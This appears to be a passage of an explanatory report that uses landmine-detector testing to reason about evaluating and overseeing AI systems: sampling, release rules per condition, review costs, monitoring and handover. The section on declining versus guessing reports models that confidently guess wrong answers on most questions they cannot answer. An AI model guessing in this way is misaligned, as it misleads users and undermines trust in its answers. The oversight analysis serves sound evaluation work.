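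Adaptive testing uses early results to decide where to test next. For its 80% requirement, the company could begin with ten tests in each cell. A cell with three successes is very unlikely to meet the requirement, since a system that met it would score that low less than 0.1% of the time. A cell with seven or eight successes could either meet the requirement or miss it, so further tests there are more likely to change the decision. If the company selects cells for their good early results, those results will tend to overstate the cells' true success rates. It should approve these cells on new tests or use a sequential method that corrects for the selection.

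Testers can also get more from each test by recording more than success or failure. Gasser and Thomas consider a single detection rate from a limited trial a poor guide to safety, and propose using a "margin of detection" instead. They point out that passenger aircraft manufacturers don't estimate the risk of failure by waiting for occasional failures.

Gaal's detection heights show how measuring a margin can reduce the number of tests needed. In the earlier example, the heights followed a bell curve with a mean of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the limit for a POD of 0.95 was 4.7 cm. If those two figures came from only ten measurements, a standard calculation for small samples shows, with 95% confidence, that the POD is at least 0.95 down to about 2.2 cm. A trial that recorded only finds and misses would need 59 finds at that depth to show the same. Fewer heights are needed because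 each one shows how much depth the detector had to spare. But the result holds only if the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, and like all detection heights it describes a best case. An AI evaluator who records how many of an agent's steps were correct faces a similar problem, because an agent can get nine steps out of ten right and still refund the wrong customer.

### Easy targets or difficult ones

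Testers also have to decide how difficult the tests should be. *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems* (Simonson, 1998) discusses how to estimate the probability of detection, compare systems and choose the number of mines. According to Gaal, Simonson argued that testers who want to find differences between detectors should use targets that the detectors nearly always find or nearly always miss. The confidence interval is widest when the probability of detection is 0.5 and narrowest when it is near 0 or 1, so these targets give more precise estimates.

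Gaal replies that the differences between detectors also shrink near 0 and 1. Suppose one detector has the POD curve from the earlier example, with β₀ = 3.5 and β₁ = −0.5 per centimetre, and a second detector achieves each POD 1 cm deeper. Their PODs are 0.50 and 0.62 for mines at 7 cm, and 0.95 and 0.97 for mines at 1 cm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 250 mines per detector at 7 cm and about 1,760 at 1 cm. The narrower intervals at 1 cm don't make up for the much smaller difference. Gaal also found this pattern in the November 2003 trial at Oberjettenberg.

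Who is right depends on what stays the same when the targets get easier. If the detectors differ only in how deep they reach, Gaal is right. If the gap in POD stayed at 5 percentage points, Simonson would be right, and testers would need less than a third as many targets to tell 0.95 from 0.90 as to tell 0.525 from 0.475. Some faults show up best on easy tests. If an agent's connection to the order database fails in 5% of runs, its completion rate falls by 5 percentage points on tasks that it would otherwise always complete, but by only 2.5 on tasks that it would otherwise complete half the time.

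Gaal's assumption is more realistic for metal detectors, because the signal fades with depth. Even so, Gaal recommends spreading targets from the surface down to a depth at which even the most sensitive detector finds fewer than half. If every target were placed where the POD is about 0.5, an unstable detector might do fairly well and still miss some mines at the surface, where most real mines lie. Targets below the recommended range add little, since hardly any detector would find them.

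AI evaluators find it harder to choose the difficulty of their tests. NIST reports that the question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. An evaluator who wants questions that a model will answer correctly about half the time would do better to select them using similar models' results than the writers' ratings.

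### Comparing two systems and approving one

A test that is good for comparing systems may be a poor way to approve one. To compare two systems, an evaluator wants tasks on which they differ, and can give both the same tasks so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks. Both succeed on 150, both fail on 30, model A alone succeeds on 15, and model B alone succeeds on 5. Model A's success rate is 82.5% and model B's is 77.5%.

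If each model had attempted a separate set of 200 tasks, a gap at least this large would occur about 21% of the time between equally good models, so it could easily be chance. When both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can ignore the 180 on which they agree and look at the other 20. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of these, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. The paired test therefore gives fairly good evidence that model A is better, and it requires no extra runs.

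The comparison doesn't show that model A is good enough. Model A succeeded in 165 of 200 tests, but the lower limit of its success rate at 95% confidence is below 80%, so the company hasn't shown that the model meets its 80% requirement. The 180 tasks on which the models agreed contributed nothing to the comparison, but they are most of the evidence on whether model A meets the requirement.

Approval also depends on tasks that match the intended use, so the evaluator can't swap the 150 tasks that both models completed for harder ones, even though harder tasks would probably separate the models more clearly.

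A company with a limited budget can do the two jobs in turn, first using a small set of difficult tasks to choose between several models, then running most of its tests on the chosen model in the conditions where it will be used. The second set should consist of new tasks, because the model that did best on the first set usually had some good luck, and counting those results again would make it look better than it is.

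## What to do where performance is weak or unknown

After testing, a company may find that its system does well in some conditions and badly in others, and may have no results for a few. The company then has to decide which tasks to give the system and what to do with the rest.

### Three release rules

A company can release the system everywhere if its representative average meets the requirement. The weakest-condition rule is stricter and allows release only if the system meets the requirement in every condition. A company can also decide separately for each condition, using the system where it meets the requirement and finding another solution elsewhere.

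The average rule suits a company that can't tell in time which condition a task belongs to. Such a company has to treat all tasks alike, and if every error costs the same, the average determines its losses.

The weakest-condition rule protects a company when the mix of tasks changes. If the system succeeds at least 92% of the time in every condition, it will succeed at least 92% of the time overall, whatever the mix of those conditions. The rule matters most when someone has a reason to look for the weak spot. If a refund agent is easy to fool in one language, fraudsters will write in that language, even if it was rare in the test.

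But failure in one small condition can block the whole release. Dividing the tasks more finely raises this risk, because the system is then more likely to fail a test by chance in a condition it handles well.

Hsu and colleagues use a similar rule for the safety requirements of banks' AI agents. The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before testing, and an agent that fails a safety floor can't be approved, however high its average result. They also grade the evidence for an agent's autonomy, operational design domain (ODD), permitted actions and controls. Level 1 evidence comes from the bank's own documents, level 2 from its own tests and level 3 from an independent assessor's tests. The overall grade is the lowest of the four, so thorough tests of an agent's permitted actions can't make up for untested controls.

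A company that approves an AI system separately for each operating condition can use it where it works without exposing other users to its failures. Mine-clearance authorities plan this way. CMAA's *Clearance Requirements Demining*, a 2014 standard from the Cambodian Mine Action and Victim Assistance Authority, requires plans to give the clearance method for each section of a site where hazards and required depths vary. Afghanistan's standard for clearing former battlefields, *Annex A to Article 4 extension request AMAS 06.02 Battle Area Clearance* (2024), allows different depths in different areas, depending on the hazard and how people will use the land. To approve conditions separately, a company must be able to recognise each condition before the system acts and have an alternative for the conditions it excludes.

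### A worked example

Suppose a company's tasks fall into three conditions. An error costs €100, and a human review costs €8 and catches every error.

| | Condition A | Condition B | Condition C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Success rate | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost per task if the AI works alone | €2 | €10 | €40 |
| Cost per task with review | €8 | €8 | €8 |

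Review is worth its cost if the AI fails on more than 8% of tasks, so the break-even success rate is 0.92. The AI's average success rate is 0.949, and the average rule would release it everywhere. The cost per task would be:

0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = €5.10

Under the weakest-condition rule, B and C both fail, so staff would review everything at a cost of €8 per task. If the company permits each condition separately, the AI works alone in A and staff review B and C:

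0.80 × 2 + 0.20 × 8 = €3.20

The company should therefore set the AI's permissions for each condition separately, provided that sorting costs less than €1.90 per task. This policy would also limit costs if the mix of tasks changed. If C grew to 30% of tasks and A shrank to 55%, the cost would rise to €4.70 per task, compared with €14.60 if the AI worked alone in every condition.

### Imperfect reviewers

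Real reviewers miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, a reviewed task in B costs €8 for the review plus a fifth of the original €10, which makes €10. Review of B then only breaks even. Review of C still pays, because it lowers the cost from €40 to €16. In general, review is worthwhile if:

error rate × cost of an error × share of errors caught > cost of a review

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as they get used to a system. Hsu and colleagues cite automation research showing that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged, and to approve its actions by reflex. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

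A more direct test is to plant errors. The company occasionally shows reviewers a proposal with an important error, and blocks the action before it can do harm. If reviewers catch 32 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 64–91%, so the company still can't tell whether reviewing B is worthwhile. It should plant the errors during ordinary shifts, because reviewers with an unusually light workload would probably catch more.

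Deminers have a similar attention problem, since they may check hundreds of harmless signals for each mine. Guelle and colleagues write that staying careful with every signal takes self-discipline and strict supervision. A reviewer who sees one error in ten tasks has an easier job but much less personal reason to stay alert.

### Unrecognised cases and uncertain rates

The company may also fail to recognise some tasks. If 20% of C cases go unrecognised and nobody reviews them, the average cost of a C case, with perfect review of the rest, rises from €8 to:

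0.80 × 8 + 0.20 × 40 = €14.40

This adds €0.32 to the cost of an average task. Wrongly sending A cases to review can add more. If the sorting program does this to 10% of A cases, at an extra €6 each, the average cost rises by €0.48. A program that catches more C cases by flagging many more A cases might therefore raise the average cost.

B's success rate may be uncertain too. If the AI succeeded in 45 of 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval is 0.78–0.97, which includes the break-even rate of 0.92. If the true rate is 0.95, reviewing B wastes €3 per case, or €45,000 a year for a company with 100,000 tasks. If it is 0.85, letting the AI work alone would cost €7 more per case than review. The company therefore has good reason to test B further.

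Reviewing B provides some of this evidence with little extra work, because each review shows whether the AI was right. If the AI is right in 475 of the next 500 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.93–0.97, and the company can stop reviewing most B cases. This works only if the reviewers are reliable. If they catch 80% of errors, an AI with a true success rate of 0.90 will appear to have a rate of 0.92, which is the break-even rate. The company should have a second person check a sample of the approved cases before it relies on the count.

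### What deminers do in difficult ground

Deminers often have to clear land where their detectors work poorly. Guelle and colleagues describe a scale from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) that rates how much the ground interferes with a detector. At the medium level, low-metal mines are harder to detect, and at the high level, conventional detectors are unusable. A team may still be able to use detectors safely on medium-level ground if it contains no low-metal mines.

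Changing the detector sometimes solves the problem. At one site, the existing detectors could miss the expected mines at the required depth, even at a setting so sensitive that they made a constant noise. A trial model found them at its lowest sensitivity, which also let it ignore tiny scraps of metal. But deminers checked one another's work with a different detector, which signalled on those scraps. Nobody had told the supervisor, who had been away, that scraps this small no longer meant a clearance failure, so the supervisor suspended the new model until the managers cleared up the misunderstanding. A company that changes its AI system should tell the people who check the system's work what to expect.

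A team can also add a second sensor. According to GICHD's *Guidebook on Detection Technologies and Systems for Humanitarian Demining* (2006), several groups showed that adding ground-penetrating radar to a metal detector made deminers more productive without making them less safe.

Dogs detect the smell of explosive, so they don't react to harmless metal. Teams normally run at least two dogs over the same ground. Dogs can't reliably pinpoint a mine in a dense minefield. Where mines are scattered, deminers still search several metres around each place a dog indicates. In Mozambique, one programme used more dogs to narrow the search area, and the average number of detector signals per mine fell from 550 to 330.

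If a detector signals constantly, deminers may put it aside and excavate the whole surface to the required depth. Guelle and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that where there are more than three pieces of metal per square metre, this can be faster than safely digging up each one. It is still slow, so teams usually do it only in small areas where they know there are mines.

A demining team can advance more slowly where its detector can only just reach the mines. The area in which a detector finds a given mine generally shrinks with depth, so moving the search head too far forward between sweeps can leave gaps. Deminers can measure this area in the local soil and move the head forward in shorter steps to match.

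Finally, a team can agree with the authorities to record a shallower cleared depth. Any deeper mines stay in the ground, so the land may be safe for grazing but not for digging foundations.

### The standards on depth and remaining risk

The International Mine Action Standards let clearance depth vary between countries. They used to define clearance as removing or destroying all hazards in a specified area to a specified depth. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* explains that this definition wasn't enough for places such as buildings with improvised bombs, and that a 2018 revision widened it. South Sudan's National Mine Action Authority's *National Technical Standards and Guidelines* (2025) use the wider wording, "to a specified depth or other agreed parameters".

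The national authority, or an organisation acting for it, determines the clearance depth, according to the international definition that GICHD quotes. *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021) adds that national standards should set a minimum clearance depth and a minimum target size. A depth is of little use without a target size, because a detector that finds a large mine at 13 cm may miss a small one at that depth.

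Cambodia requires clearance to a depth of at least 13 cm for anti-personnel mines and 30 cm for anti-vehicle mines, measured from the original surface to the top of the mine. Teams must test their detectors every day and record the results. They can adjust the required depth as they learn more about a site, but they must consult CMAA and record the change. If a team's detector reaches only 10 cm, the team needs another method, because it can't declare land cleared to a depth below the national minimum.

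The United Nations Mine Action Service standard *Risk Management in Mine Action* (2019) defines residual risk as the risk that remains after "all reasonable effort" to find and remove explosives. An organisation has made all reasonable effort when the expected results would not justify committing more resources. The residual risk is tolerable if the people affected are willing to accept it and are confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled.

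The definition leaves much to judgement. GICHD's *Residual Risk Management* says it is unclear what "all reasonable effort" means when an organisation surveys land for explosives. But the standard gives the people affected a say, unlike the cost calculation for conditions A, B and C. With that calculation, a company could find that taking a risk saves money overall, even though the customers who bear the risk would refuse it.

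### Choosing an AI option

Each response to difficult ground has a rough equivalent for AI:

| In difficult ground | For an AI system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excavate without a detector | Exclude the condition and give its tasks to staff | There may be too few staff, so users wait or go without |
| Add radar or dogs | Add a second AI system | Both systems may fail on the same tasks |
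| Advance more slowly | Have a person check each answer | The person may approve answers without reading them |
| Record a shallower cleared depth | Narrow the system's permissions, for example so that it can propose refunds but not issue them | Staff may grant the old permissions again to save time |
| Change the detector and repeat the depth test | Improve or replace the system and retest it | The new version may fail where the old one succeeded |

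UNMAS warns that reducing one risk can create another. Clearing a minefield protects the people who live nearby but puts deminers in danger. Similarly, sending every difficult case to staff may overload them and make them less careful.

The value of a second system depends on whether both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose B consists of yes-or-no questions, and two systems each have a success rate of 0.90. The company accepts an answer if they agree and sends the question to staff if they don't. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions and they will disagree on 18%. The cost per question, apart from running the second system, is:

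0.01 × 100 + 0.18 × 8 = €2.44

This is much cheaper than reviewing every question for €8. But if half of each system's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of questions and the cost rises to €5.80. If they always fail together, the second system catches none of the first one's errors.

Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design. Two systems built on the same model may therefore share many weaknesses. The company can check this by giving both systems the same test tasks and counting the tasks that both get wrong.

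A second system helps less in C. Two independent systems with success rates of 0.60 would agree on 52% of yes-or-no questions, and 31% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. The company would do better to give C to staff until it has improved the system.

Improving the system takes longer than the other options but may remove the cause of the problem. The company should use some of the failed C cases for this and test the new version on different ones. Otherwise the system may only have learned the answers to the old cases.

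### Conditions nobody has tested

Suppose the company starts receiving tasks in a new condition, D, that it hasn't tested. The system might do as well there as in A or as badly as in C. More tests of C would mostly confirm what the company already knows, but a few tests of D could change its decision. The company would therefore be wrong to put C and D on the same list of exclusions and forget about them.

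Until it has results, the company can have staff review every D case and count the AI's successes. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 0.92, it needs 36 successes in a row, or a longer test if it decides beforehand to allow a failure. If a single error in D could be very harmful, the company should first test the system on past cases.

Mine-clearance standards also have rules for missing information. If a Cambodian team lacks reliable information about how deep the local mines lie, it must use the national minimum depths. Hsu and colleagues classify a bank's agent as "unprofiled" if nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it can't continue. The bank then has to fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

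Some untested conditions are more extreme versions of tested ones, such as longer inputs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes testing a system near and beyond the edges of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) to find where it stops working safely. For instance, an assistant might succeed on 95% of 5,000-word inputs, 93% of 10,000-word inputs and 80% of 20,000-word inputs. A company that requires 92% could set the limit at 10,000 words, or lower to leave a margin for error. The institute warns that such results may not apply to new situations outside the tested limits, so this test would not show how well the assistant handles a new language.

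### Recognising limits and handing over

The most dependable way to keep a system within its limits is usually to check for them outside the model. A simple program can count the words in a request, identify its language or refuse a refund above €100. This works well for conditions that are easy to define, but such a program won't recognise an unusually confusing question.

In such cases, the system itself has to detect that it may be wrong. In the worked example, it should hand over any task on which its chance of success is below 92%. But it can estimate that chance badly, and Rabanser and colleagues found no recent improvement on GAIA in how well models distinguish their successes from their failures. A separate predictor of success on each task may help, provided someone has tested it on similar tasks.

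Models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, but on the firm's test of factual knowledge, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates don't show how many wrong answers a user will get, because that also depends on how many questions the model can answer. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest and declines the others, while a second answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first answers 23.6% of all questions wrongly and the second 2.4%. If an error costs €100 and staff handle each declined question for €8, the first model costs about €25 per question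 and the second about €7. If an error cost only €8, the first model would be cheaper. A company should therefore measure both accuracy and the guessing rate on its own tasks before choosing a model.

Agents need limits on their actions as well as their answers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three separate checks in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The first compares the agent's plan with its instructions and rules, the second checks whether current conditions lie within its ODD, and the third controls each action as it happens.

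In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a medical procedure, so the second check removes it from the plan. The corridor to another is dim but within the robot's limits, so the robot may go there at reduced speed. The same check can limit which tools an agent may use and how long it may act before someone checks on it. If conditions get worse, the system restricts the plan or hands control to a person.

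Even if the three checks fail in related ways, all three will work in at least 97% of cases if each works in 99%, because their failure rates add up to 3%. Bensalem and colleagues argue for this design but don't test a complete system, and they acknowledge that these rates are still hard to estimate from real use.

An agent can also do harm by stopping at the wrong moment. If it has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, stopping leaves the customer without a flight. Hsu and colleagues want evidence that an agent working without approval can stop dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data and undo changes. When a person takes over, they recommend measuring how long that person needs to gain competent control, what information the agent passes on and what it does in the meantime.

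### Monitoring and retesting

A system that works well at release may get worse later. Many metal detectors make a regular "confidence click" to show that they are working normally. Deminers usually also check for themselves by holding the detector over something metal, such as the eyelets on their boots. Neither check shows that the detector would find a small mine at the required depth, so teams also test it on a buried target. Guelle and colleagues recommend repeating the full set-up whenever someone has turned the detector off or the temperature has changed by 10°C.

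An AI company can monitor its system by reviewing a small random sample of the cases that the AI handles alone. With 100,000 tasks a year, reviewing 1% of A cases means about 67 reviews a month and adds only €0.06 to the average cost of a task. If the company investigates whenever reviewers find at least five errors in a month, a system whose success rate is still 0.98 will trigger an investigation by chance in about 1% of months. If the rate has fallen to 0.90, the company has about an 81% chance of noticing within a month. A smaller fall would take longer to detect. The company should investigate a very harmful error immediately, even if it is the only one.

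Some changes call for new tests before an agent keeps running. Hsu and colleagues list a new area of use, more consequential actions, the removal of an important control, and a change of model that could alter the tested behaviour. Any of these would normally cancel the agent's approval. For a platform that hosts many agents, they recommend recording which components each agent depends on, so that an update triggers new tests only for the agents it affects.

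After a model update, the company should repeat the tests in each condition, even if the average has improved. Suppose the company released B from review after finding a success rate of 0.95. An update raises the rate in A from 0.98 to 0.99 but lowers it in B to 0.91. The average rises by 0.2 percentage points, but B has fallen below the break-even rate and needs review again. The company can avoid this by keeping the old version in use until the new one has passed the tests.

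### Legal duties to state limits

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to name the intended patients and users in a device's instructions, and to describe the device's performance, remaining risks and limitations of use.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Providers must state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

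In the United States, the duties depend partly on the type of device. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule covers medical image analysers, such as software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. It requires the label to describe situations in which the device may fail or perform worse than expected, for example with poor images or certain groups of patients. The label must also break down test results by relevant factors, such as the imaging equipment. This comes close to requiring a map of performance across operating conditions.

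US law also lets device makers seek approval in advance for planned software changes. In its guidance, the FDA asks them to describe how they will develop and test each change. Makers can then update a device within the approved plan without submitting a new application for each change.

A stated limit protects patients only if the hospital acts on it. If a system's label lists poor performance on images from old scanners, the hospital still has to identify those images and send them to a radiologist. Companies in other fields may have no comparable duty. In April 2026, for instance, US banking regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk.

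### When exclusion denies people a service

Excluding a weak condition can be unfair to the people excluded. If a company's assistant answers only in English, Amharic speakers may have to wait two days for a reply that English speakers get in a minute. The assistant may work badly in Amharic because its developers collected too little data in the language, in which case exclusion adds to an existing disadvantage.

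Mine clearance shows how much harm caution can do. Guelle and colleagues note that people abandon huge areas of land because of mines, which severely affects their lives. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* adds that fear of legal liability can make authorities hesitate to release land for use. An organisation that considers only the accidents it might cause will probably keep too much land closed.

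Staff can still serve customers in conditions where the AI is not used. In the worked example, staff review every C case, so these customers get better answers than the AI alone would give. But the €8 review cost doesn't include the cost of waiting. If a delay costs the customer more than €32, review is worse overall than an immediate answer from the AI, even though the AI fails 40% of the time. For an urgent question, a prompt answer with a clear warning might be better than a correct answer two days later.

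The company may also have little financial reason to improve the AI's performance on C. Raising its success rate from 0.60 to 0.95 would lower the cost of a C case from €8 to €5. At 5,000 cases a year, that would save €15,000 annually, which may be much less than the improvement would cost. Once staff handle C cases, the company could leave those cases with them indefinitely.

The weakest-condition rule would give the company a stronger reason to act, because nobody could use the system until it worked well enough in C. But if performance in C is very hard to improve, everyone else loses the benefit without any gain for the people in C. A better compromise is to release the system in A on condition that people in C get a human service of similar quality. The company should set a date and a budget for improving C, and publish waiting times for each condition so that others can check whether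 it keeps its promise.

UNMAS advises risk managers to consult different groups because the likelihood and consequences of a risk can vary greatly between them. Amharic speakers might prefer a fast but unreliable assistant for questions about opening hours and a person for refunds. The company can offer them that choice, provided it tells them how often the assistant is right in Amharic rather than its overall average.
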